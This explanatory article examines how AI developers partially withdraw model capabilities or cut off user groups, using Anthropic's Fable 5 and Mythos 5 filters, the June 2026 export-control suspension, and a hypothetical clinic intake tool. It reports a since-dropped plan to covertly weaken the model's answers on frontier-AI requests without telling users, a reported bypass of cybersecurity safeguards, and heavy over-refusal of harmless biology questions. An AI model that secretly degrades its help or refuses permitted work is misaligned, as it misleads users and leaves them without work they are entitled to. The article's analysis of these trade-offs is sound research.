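# Partial withdrawal of AI model capabilities and its effects on the people who depend on them

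## What is a partial withdrawal, and who stands downstream of it?

A partial withdrawal happens when the developer of an AI model removes or weakens one of the model's capabilities, or cuts off one group of users, while otherwise keeping the model in service. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which answer requests in ordinary language and can also write code, read images or operate other software. People use them through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers. Either way, the model runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control, so the developer can change the service overnight without users having to install anything.

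Partial withdrawals take two forms. A capability cut removes something the model did, for all or most users. A group cut removes access for one class of users, such as minors or the residents of one country. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a small capability cut. It kept the models available but dropped three settings (temperature, top_p and top_k) from a new version of its API. Programmers had used these settings to control how random the model's answers were. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of what it is phasing out, a program that sends any of the three through the new version gets an error.

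A partial withdrawal differs from a retirement, which permanently shuts down a whole model version. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and all requests to the model fail once the notice period ends. A partial withdrawal also differs from an outage, which nobody decides on and which ends when engineers repair the fault. A capability that the developer never released doesn't count as withdrawn either, because nobody has come to rely on it. If a model has never checked prescriptions, some doctors may be disappointed, but none have arranged their working day around it.

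The line between retiring a model and cutting a capability is not always clear. If a developer retires a model and the recommended successor lacks one of its abilities, the change is a capability cut for customers who needed that ability, whatever the developer calls it.

### The chain from developer to end user

There are often several companies between a model's developer and the person who reads the model's answer. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI activities; the recipient is downstream. An upstream company's decisions affect everyone further along the chain, including consumers.

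In a hypothetical clinic, patients in the waiting room describe their symptoms and list their medicines on a tablet. An intake tool then gives the doctor a one-page summary, with a warning about any combination of medicines worth checking. The clinic buys the tool from a six-person software firm. The firm is an integrator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. It has no dealings with the model's developer and instead rents access from a cloud reseller, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud that offers several developers' models alongside its own storage and computing. The patients, the nurse and the doctor are end users, who use the integrator's product and may not know which model it runs on.

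Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit on what each party can see the "accountability horizon". An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with, but it may know nothing about parties further along the chain. In the example, the developer knows the reseller, the reseller knows the six-person firm as a paying customer, the firm knows the clinic, and only the clinic knows the patients. Control is divided in the same way. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third adds filters and company knowledge, and each can generally see and change only the part it manages.

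Some of this ignorance is deliberate, and some of it protects people. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not share customers' requests or the model's answers with the developers whose models it resells through its Bedrock service. This protects patients' privacy but removes the developer's most direct way of learning that clinics use its model. Developers also publish little of what they do know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure questions, one of which asks for the top five outside products that use the model. Use after release, and its effects, were among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of some others.

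Looking up the chain is no easier. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a downstream developer cannot probe a supplier's model as it could its own. Suppliers also withhold what they know about risks, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), most likely for commercial reasons, so it never reaches the user. Cen and colleagues tried to map these relationships using more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Private deals do not appear in public documents, though, and the coverage is densest around the big developers, so a six-person firm that sells intake software would probably be missing.

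Even a change that the developer announces properly can reach customers further downstream late or in a different form. The clearest evidence concerns full retirement, not partial withdrawal. Anthropic switched off Claude Haiku 3 on its own API on 20 April 2026, whereas Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gave 23 August as the end date for the same model on Google's service. Amazon also sets its own dates, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says that only those dates apply to Bedrock customers. Anthropic emails customers who actively use a retiring model on its API, but advises customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them and not to rely on an email. The six-person firm therefore has to check the dates itself, and the clinic does not know that there are any dates to check.

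Dependence along the chain is also lopsided. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a provider may depend only a little on each customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for functions its business cannot do without. Providers use that position to write contracts that let them change, withdraw or cancel services at will. Customers cannot easily leave, either. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another.

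Suppose the developer, unaware of the clinic, decides that its model should no longer discuss dangerous doses of medicines, because a poisoner could ask the same questions. The reseller passes the change along. The intake tool still requests a list of risky combinations for every patient, but the model now returns a refusal. If the software treats the missing list as an empty one, the doctor sees a summary with no warnings. This is a silent failure, a breakage that raises no visible error.

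### What a developer can restrict

The first systematic statement of the measures open to a developer after release came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published. "First" needs a qualification, since their list draws heavily on an appendix in an earlier 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues put a procedure around the list, which they adapted from the way computer-security teams handle incidents: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn. They had catastrophic risks in mind, such as a model that turns out to help people design pathogens. They sorted the measures into five kinds, which would look like this from the invented clinic:

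| Kind of restriction | Example | Effect on the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | The developer keeps the model open only to an allowlist, a list of approved users who keep what others lose | The tool stops unless someone put the software firm on the list |
| Limits on frequency | The developer caps the number of requests per hour | Summaries stall on a busy Monday morning |
| Limits on capabilities | The developer shortens the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once | Long medical histories no longer fit |
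| Limits on use cases | The developer bans high-stakes uses, medical ones among them | The tool breaches the terms of use, even if it still works |
| Full shutdown | The developer takes the model off the market | The tool stops at every clinic that has it |

A permanent full shutdown is retirement. The other four are partial withdrawals whenever they take away something people already had. A developer can also limit capabilities with a filter, such as a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers and triggers a block when they fall in a restricted class. A harmless request that the classifier blocks is a false positive.

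O'Brien and colleagues want developers to combine these measures and target them narrowly, so that fewer bystanders suffer. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company learns that hostile groups are using agents based on its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back an hourly limit on requests and exempts the safety-critical customers already on its allowlist. It contacts the others to discuss a fallback, such as a weaker model, another provider or a human, to use in place of the withdrawn capability. (O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers beforehand.) The plan works only if the company can tell who its safety-critical customers are. The clinic, two companies away from the developer, uses a downstream application. O'Brien and colleagues concede in a footnote that such users may be harder to identify than paying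 customers, and that finding them may take identity checks and data sharing.

O'Brien and colleagues also warn that dependence makes developers slower to restrict a model. As more people adopt it, and for more sensitive work, customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will push harder against any cut. A developer that expects this may neglect its tools for restricting access or set too high a threshold for using them. By contrast, they cite two models that were shut down before many people depended on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. These two cases do not show that companies act late on models with many dependants, and O'Brien and colleagues measured no delays. The incentive is still plausible, and it means that the reliance that makes a withdrawal harmful also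 tends to postpone it, while more people come to rely on the model.

### Why developers withdraw things

O'Brien and colleagues mainly considered misuse as the reason for a partial withdrawal. A developer that sees people extracting malware or pathogen designs from its model can filter those answers and leave the rest alone.

Sometimes a government forces a partial withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. By December, Anthropic's lifecycle list showed both as active.

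Liability is a less visible motive. A developer that fears a lawsuit over a wrong dose may prefer a model that refuses to name doses. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers disclaim responsibility in their contracts. This should weaken the motive, but a patient has signed no contract with the developer and may not be bound by the disclaimer.

Privacy can lead to withdrawal in more than one way. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. On Bedrock, customers who want Anthropic's Fable 5 models must let AWS keep their requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days and review them if needed. An account that forbids all storage gets an error, unless AWS, in coordination with Anthropic, has approved an exception. A clinic whose rules on patient data keep it from using these models hasn't lost a capability,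 because it never had them and earlier Claude models don't have this condition. But if Anthropic retired every model without the condition, the same rule would in effect withdraw capabilities from the customers who are most careful with data.

Cost is another reason to withdraw a capability. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and the same pressure applies to expensive features of models that stay in service.

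Commercial rivalry is the hardest reason to establish, since companies seldom give it. On 29 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor, that it would wind down the contract under which Cursor offers OpenAI's models. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, after earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. iTnews' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for Cursor* also reported the decision in the context of the purchase. Because Musk's companies compete with OpenAI, distrust and rivalry would both have favored ending the contract, and outsiders cannot separate them. The motive makes little difference to the roughly one million people who pay for Cursor. Under OpenAI's plan they could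 still connect their own OpenAI accounts, but they would need a separate arrangement with OpenAI.

Developers largely cannot withdraw capabilities from open-weight models, because they publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out because the restrictions on their list are largely unenforceable once copies are in circulation. If the six-person firm ran an open-weight model on its own server, the developer could not later take away the medicine warnings, nor could it remove a danger it discovered in the model. However, most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on computers owned by cloud companies, which can also stop hosting a model. A firm that rents an open-weight model by the request therefore still depends on its host, though it can take the same model to another one.

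A partial withdrawal raises two questions for people who depend on a model that someone else runs. The first is what breaks and whether anyone notices. The second is what a company owes to people who came to rely on a capability it had reserved the right to remove, when it may not know that those people exist.

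## How is one capability switched off, and why does the cut spread to harmless uses?

Switching off a capability seldom removes it from the model. The developer usually puts a barrier between the user and a skill the model still has. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with them, reports that both have the same weights. Mythos 5 will look for weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them. Fable 5 could do the same, but Anthropic put filters around it. Whether anyone notices a cut depends mostly on the kind of barrier, because an integrator may get an error, a refusal, a weaker answer or no sign at all.

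### What the integrator sees

A developer can train a model to refuse requests in a restricted area by showing it many such requests paired with suitable refusals, until it declines similar ones. This changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses that version. The integrator typically receives the refusal as ordinary prose, which Anthropic classes as a standard text response, so a program can't detect it from the format. According to another Anthropic guide, however, these refusals arrive with the same refusal marker as a filter block, so a careful integrator checks both the marker and the text. Trained refusals can be fairly precise. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless requests on topics that its usage policy covers. Still, Anthropic treats training as one imperfect layer among several.

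Classifiers work from outside the model, so the developer can retune or replace one without touching the weights. In Anthropic's own apps, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice. On the API, the default is to block the request without passing it to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response has HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful request, so monitoring software that counts errors misses the refusal. The answer is empty, and a separate field contains the word "refusal", usually with the policy area that set off the classifier. In a batch job, where a program submits many requests together, a refused item is labelled "succeeded". If the classifier triggers partway through an answer, the integrator receives the part already generated and has to discard it.

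Integrators can ask the API to retry blocked requests on a weaker model, and the response names the model that answered. The automatic version, still in beta, runs on Anthropic's API and on one of Google Cloud's Claude services. Elsewhere, integrators have to set up the retry in their own software. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Fallbacks* that the automatic fallback in its model-testing tool has no effect on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The six-person firm that sells the intake tool rents its model from a reseller, so its software would get only the refusal unless one of the six had written a retry.

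Removing an endpoint (an address where programs send one type of request) or a parameter (a setting sent with the request) is cruder and much easier to notice. Programs that still use it get an error, as they did when Anthropic removed the three settings for randomness. Everyone who used the setting loses it, whatever they used it for. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, describes a more gradual removal. To hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output, Anthropic stopped accounts opened from that day on from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Existing accounts kept this ability, so nobody lost anything they relied on that day, but a small number of customers' integrations will need changes when later models come out.

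A developer can also change its usage policy without changing the software. The integrator's program runs as before, and the only sign is an updated legal page or perhaps an email. Integrators that comply lose the capability, while those that ignore the change keep it until someone enforces the rule, so a policy change alone hurts honest customers most. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models when it built a classifier to enforce the ban, reasoning that the written rule did least to restrain the people most willing to break it.

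Customers who reach a lowered limit get errors on the API and have to pay for further use in the apps. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had suspended it for everyone in June, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week. After that they needed paid credits. A request that a classifier blocks still counts against the customer's rate limit, and if the fallback model has reached its own limit, the API returns the refusal without retrying. On a busy Monday, the clinic could therefore get refusals to the same questions that the weaker fallback model had answered on Sunday.

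### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The launch itself took nothing away from existing users, because the older Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. But an integrator that switched its software from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, expecting better answers, got refusals to biology questions that Opus had answered the week before.

Dangerous biology is hard to block on its own, partly because it overlaps with useful biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A request for help with either can look much like a request from someone who intends harm, and that person would probably disguise it as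 legitimate research.

So the developer has to choose where the classifier draws its line. Anthropic drew it well inside the harmless side, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls the range between that line and the requests it really wants to stop the safety margin, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains most fully. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch. A wide margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. It also limits the damage when someone finds a gap in the filter, since most gaps let through only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless.

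A filter can block mostly harmless requests because they far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 requests, it blocks about 101, of which about 100 are harmless. These numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for something rare will produce a similar imbalance unless it wrongly blocks only a tiny share of harmless requests.

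Anthropic knowingly accepted this because it wanted people in other fields to have the model quickly. It estimated that waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. That estimate looks about right, as the narrower biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch. The decision helped programmers, who got the model two months early, more than biologists, whom the new model sent back to the previous one.

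Filters also affect harmless work because they check material that the user didn't write. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity filter on Claude Opus 5, a later model. A first-stage detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the request and the answer. The check covers all the model's input, including files, search results and connected tools. A programmer who asks only for a tidier menu may get the weaker model because of a file elsewhere in the project.

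One of Anthropic's classifiers blocks requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning. Anthropic says a template with a field named "reasoning" is a common cause of these blocks. The software firm might well have added such a field so that the doctor could see why the tool raised a warning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the refusals would continue until somebody rewrote the template.

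When Fable 5 returned in July, its cybersecurity filter was stricter. Amazon researchers had reported a way round the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models on sale at the time could also do. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported this increase, but Anthropic did not publish its size. This was a capability cut, because programmers who had used Fable 5 in June got a more restricted service under the same name in July.

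On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

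The 85% figure was described in August as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic described it as the fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The difference hardly matters to a parent trying to understand a blood test, but a toxicologist may have seen no improvement at all, even if both descriptions are accurate.

Filters have interrupted cybersecurity users less often since September, when Fable 5.1 reduced interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some of the reduction came from better detection and some from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic did not say how much came from each. Professionals who need more access can apply for Mythos models through verification programmes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*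 (2026) confirms that the November version of Fable keeps strong filters in both fields.

### The limits that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic also restricted help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card text, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that text, Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests, instead of passing them to another model, but its help would be less effective and users would not be told. The card listed three techniques for this: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs ("steering vectors"), and adding a small set of extra trained parameters. The failure Anthropic intended would have been silent, because an integrator would have received a normal response under the name Fable 5, with no refusal marker to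 check for.

Protests began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling that a company could underhandedly degrade his access. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so if that estimate was right, few of them would have noticed much. But nobody outside the company could have tested the estimate, and affected researchers would have had no way of knowing that the limits applied to them.

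By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The company kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that it did so because of the ban on building competing systems and because it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from improving their chips with Claude's help.

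Anthropic said it first chose a hidden filter to limit false positives, in an explanation that Willison also quoted. It argued that people can probe a visible filter for ways around it, because every block gives them information, so a visible filter has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden filter, it said, can be narrower and ship quickly, with very few false positives. After switching to a visible filter, the company warned that users might see more false positives.

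The reasoning is plausible, but it is based on the number of false positives and leaves out how much harm each one does. Someone who sees a block can use another model or complain, and complaints help the developer correct the filter. A deliberately weakened answer may lead people to build on it or spend days looking for a mistake of their own. For people downstream, more visible blocks are probably better than fewer weakened answers, and Anthropic came to the same view when it called its first choice the wrong trade-off.

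### What an average hides

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its filters triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That average is of little use to any single customer. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests in a restricted domain, such as biology, and 0.1% of harmless requests outside it. If 2% of all traffic falls inside the domain, the overall false positive rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. A developer could honestly publish that figure even though the filter blocks one in ten harmless requests in the restricted domain.

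A health app with 60% of its requests inside the domain would have a block rate of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.1%, or about 6%, which is 20 times the published figure. Many apps also need more than one call to the model to finish a task. If a task takes 20 calls, and each has an independent 6% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%.

| Traffic | Share inside the domain | Harmless requests blocked | Chance of a block somewhere in a 20-call task |
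|---|---|---|---|
| All customers together | 2% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Health app | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Tax app | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |

The 71% is too high for most real software because it was calculated by assuming that blocks are independent. Calls within one task tend to concern the same patient or file, so blocks cluster. Once a conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, for example, Anthropic's API sends later turns directly to that model, because Anthropic expects the stronger one to decline again. With clustering, fewer tasks hit a block, but those that do hit several. The average stays at 1.2 blocked calls per 20-call task.

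Two-thirds of this filter's false positives come from the 2% of traffic inside the domain, so the customers it affects most barely change the average. Anthropic estimated that its hidden AI-development limits affected 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent no more requests than anyone else, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. They were probably heavy users, which lowers the figure, but even at ten times the normal volume it would be around 3%, a hundred times the overall rate.

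Outside testers found the same thing in the launch version of Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, then with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must therefore have refused more than 37% of those questions. Exam questions contain much more hard science than the messages people normally send, and Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter, so no app should expect that rate today. Still, the gap between the two GPQA scores shows how much an integrator in a restricted field depended on having a fallback switched on.

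The fallback to Opus 4.8 does not fully restore performance. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks. Where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. Some of the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% may come from the tasks themselves, since the filter did not pick them at random.

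To discourage large-scale attempts at evasion, Anthropic now charges for refusals in some categories, including biology, even when the refusal comes before any output. It chose categories where it measures few false positives, but a low total across all customers can still mean a high rate at one health app, which then pays for each harmless question the filter stops.

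## What happens when one group of users is cut off?

To cut off one group of users, a developer has to decide whether each person making a request belongs to it, whereas a classifier can block a request without any information about who sent it. Developers rarely know directly who belongs to the group, so they infer it from some fact about the account. Each of these facts lets some members of the group through or shuts out people who don't belong to it.

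### How can a developer tell who belongs?

Anthropic uses all six of these signals in some form:

| Signal | What it shows | Who slips through | Who loses access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The country a request seems to come from | People using a VPN, which relays their traffic through another country | Customers whose employer routes traffic through another country |
| Payment details | The card's home country | Free users, and anyone paying with a friend's card | Migrants who still use a bank at home |
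| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Firms with opaque shareholdings, and staff who use personal accounts | Few, if the records are right |
| Declared age | What the user said at sign-up | Children who lie | Almost nobody |
| Estimated age | A rough age, from a face or from behaviour | Teenagers who look or write like adults | Young-looking adults |
| Identity document | Name and age, and on a passport nationality | People who borrow someone else's account | People who have no papers or refuse to send them |

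Location and payment checks are easy to run because the developer already has the data. According to Anthropic, only customers who are physically in a supported region can use the Claude app. Anthropic also tells customers whose cards fail that the billing address must match the card's country of origin. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some people in China, which is not a supported region, reach Claude through a VPN. Under the same rule, a French customer on a week-long business trip to Shanghai would lose the app for that week, which is probably not what anyone intended.

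Age is harder to establish. When Instagram closed AI Studio, its platform for user-made chatbot characters, to minors, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that test accounts with birth dates that made the user under 18 got a message that the page "isn't available". A child who had entered an earlier birth year at sign-up would presumably have got in.

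Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes how the company enforces its minimum age of 18. New users confirm that they are 18 or over. If an account later shows signs that its holder is younger, Anthropic disables it and emails the holder a link to Yoti, an outside company that checks ages. The holder can take a selfie, from which Yoti estimates an age, or prove their age with an identity document or Yoti's own app. Yoti tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. An adult whom Anthropic wrongly flags therefore loses access until they pass the check.

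Documents are more reliable, but they prove only what is printed on them. A passport doesn't show where its holder lives now, and most driving licences don't show nationality. Asking for them can also drive customers away. The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026) collected comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where one subscriber said of a possible ID check: "I'll simply cancel and use an open model." A few angry comments don't show how many customers would leave, but the objection is serious. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic could not work out a user's full name and address from past chats, but would have both once it had the ID.

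### Users behind an integrator

All six signals describe the account holder, who is often not the person using the model. In the clinic, requests go out from the software firm's server under the firm's account. The internet address is the server's, the card is the firm's and the shareholders are its founders. The developer would see the same information if the patient holding the tablet were a ten-year-old tourist. Because the firm gets access through a reseller, the developer can't see who the firm is either.

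Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts the end users of products built on Claude as Anthropic's users, and forbids customers from giving them access that breaks its regional rules. Anthropic can't check these people itself, so it leaves that to the customers who build the products. It lists age verification among the safeguards for organisations whose products serve minors, and calls those organisations "best situated" to understand how their users behave. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* makes the same argument, on the ground that developers control who uses their products.

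An integrator that checks ages strictly loses customers to one that doesn't. To counter this, Anthropic audits these organisations periodically. If one keeps a high rate of violations, Anthropic can close its account, and its adult users lose the product along with the children.

When an integrator uses Claude to give medical advice, Anthropic requires it to tell the patient that AI was involved, but the integrator doesn't have to name Claude. If Anthropic cuts off a group of users and a patient's tool stops working, the patient may not know which company to complain to.

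### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off a group of users, which none of the company's checks could do. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners and can apply inside the country, so the order covered foreigners living in the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used these powers against a particular frontier model, according to its article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends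 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a report of a weakness in the model's safeguards had prompted the order, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic complied but argued that the weakness was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop practically all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic later reported that researchers at a testing centre in the Commerce Department, which had sent the order, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair.

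Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, Americans lost both models too. They could fall back only on Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8.

Identity checks would probably not have given Anthropic a better option. Earlier that month it had revised its privacy policy so that from 8 July it could ask some users for identity documents. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that the company might want these checks in order to bring the two models back. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* doubted that they would help, and the policy's details support that doubt. It covered consumer plans but not business subscriptions. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), users could submit a driving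 licence instead of a passport, and a spokesperson said the checks were for a small subset of flagged accounts whose holders wanted to appeal. The government lifted the controls eight days before the policy took effect.

Checking the passport of every account holder would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that compliance could extend beyond people who log in to the company's own site to API calls, internal company tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model. For example, a nurse from Manila working at an Ohio clinic would count as a foreign national, and if the clinic's intake tool ran on Fable 5, the order would arguably cover the summaries she read. To exclude her, the clinic would have had to know about the order, know which model the tool used, and sort its staff by citizenship.

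### What customers said they lost

Security teams objected most strongly. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Earlier that month Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that they had limited time to do so before attackers caught up.

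Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* gave two examples of the work at stake. Mozilla had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in version 150 of the Firefox browser. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for many websites, had tested Mythos on live code in critical systems. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6, a weaker model, had found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The difference gives a rough idea of what a defender might miss after falling back to an older model, though Mozilla wasn't running a controlled comparison and may have put in different amounts of effort.

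These examples describe the value of such models in general but don't measure what users lost in the suspension. Mozilla's result came from a model that the order did not name, and customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days when it disappeared, so few can have rebuilt much around it. Greenberg Traurig noted that companies whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model were more exposed, since they could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. The firm advised clients to search for every place where their systems still called the two models, including fallback settings, and to check whether a supplier was still routing requests to them. It also warned that a substitute model might need its own review under sector regulations or promises made to customers, so a company with a working fallback might not be allowed to use it immediately.

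Gloster also worried about a narrower order. Technology companies rely on engineers and researchers who are not US citizens, and a ban that separated them from their American colleagues could split teams, slow software repairs and push people towards unmonitored workarounds. The total shutdown at least treated colleagues alike. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, far fewer people would have lost Fable 5, but employers would have had to deny it to some staff while allowing it to others.

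The suspension could also harm people who had never used the models. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that American security suffers if banks and infrastructure in allied countries lose the best defensive tools, because attackers can enter US systems through a weaker partner abroad. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey expected the order to put foreign customers off American suppliers in general, and feared that they would turn to Chinese companies instead. The suspension was probably too short to test either prediction.

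Some people thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and could not tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

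Swire instead thought the government wanted to stop everyone from using the models and used export controls because they were the legal tool at hand. If so, Anthropic's inability to check nationality did not undermine the order, since a total shutdown was the goal. The way the dispute ended gives this explanation some support. Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity filter, and foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same day as Americans. A stricter filter for everyone would have been an odd solution if the government had been worried specifically about foreigners.

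### How access came back

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Anthropic did not name them in its announcement, but *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described them as government organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft regained it somewhat later. The six-person software firm, which rents its model from a reseller, would have been in that last group, although the order did not depend on where customers bought access.

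Fable 5 was off for almost three weeks. Anthropic could say only that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, so customers had to plan without a return date. When a model is permanently retired with 60 days' notice, an integrator knows that moving to another model will be worth the work. In June, an integrator could spend a week rewriting its software for a substitute and then find that the original had come back.

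### Cuts by ownership, age and military work

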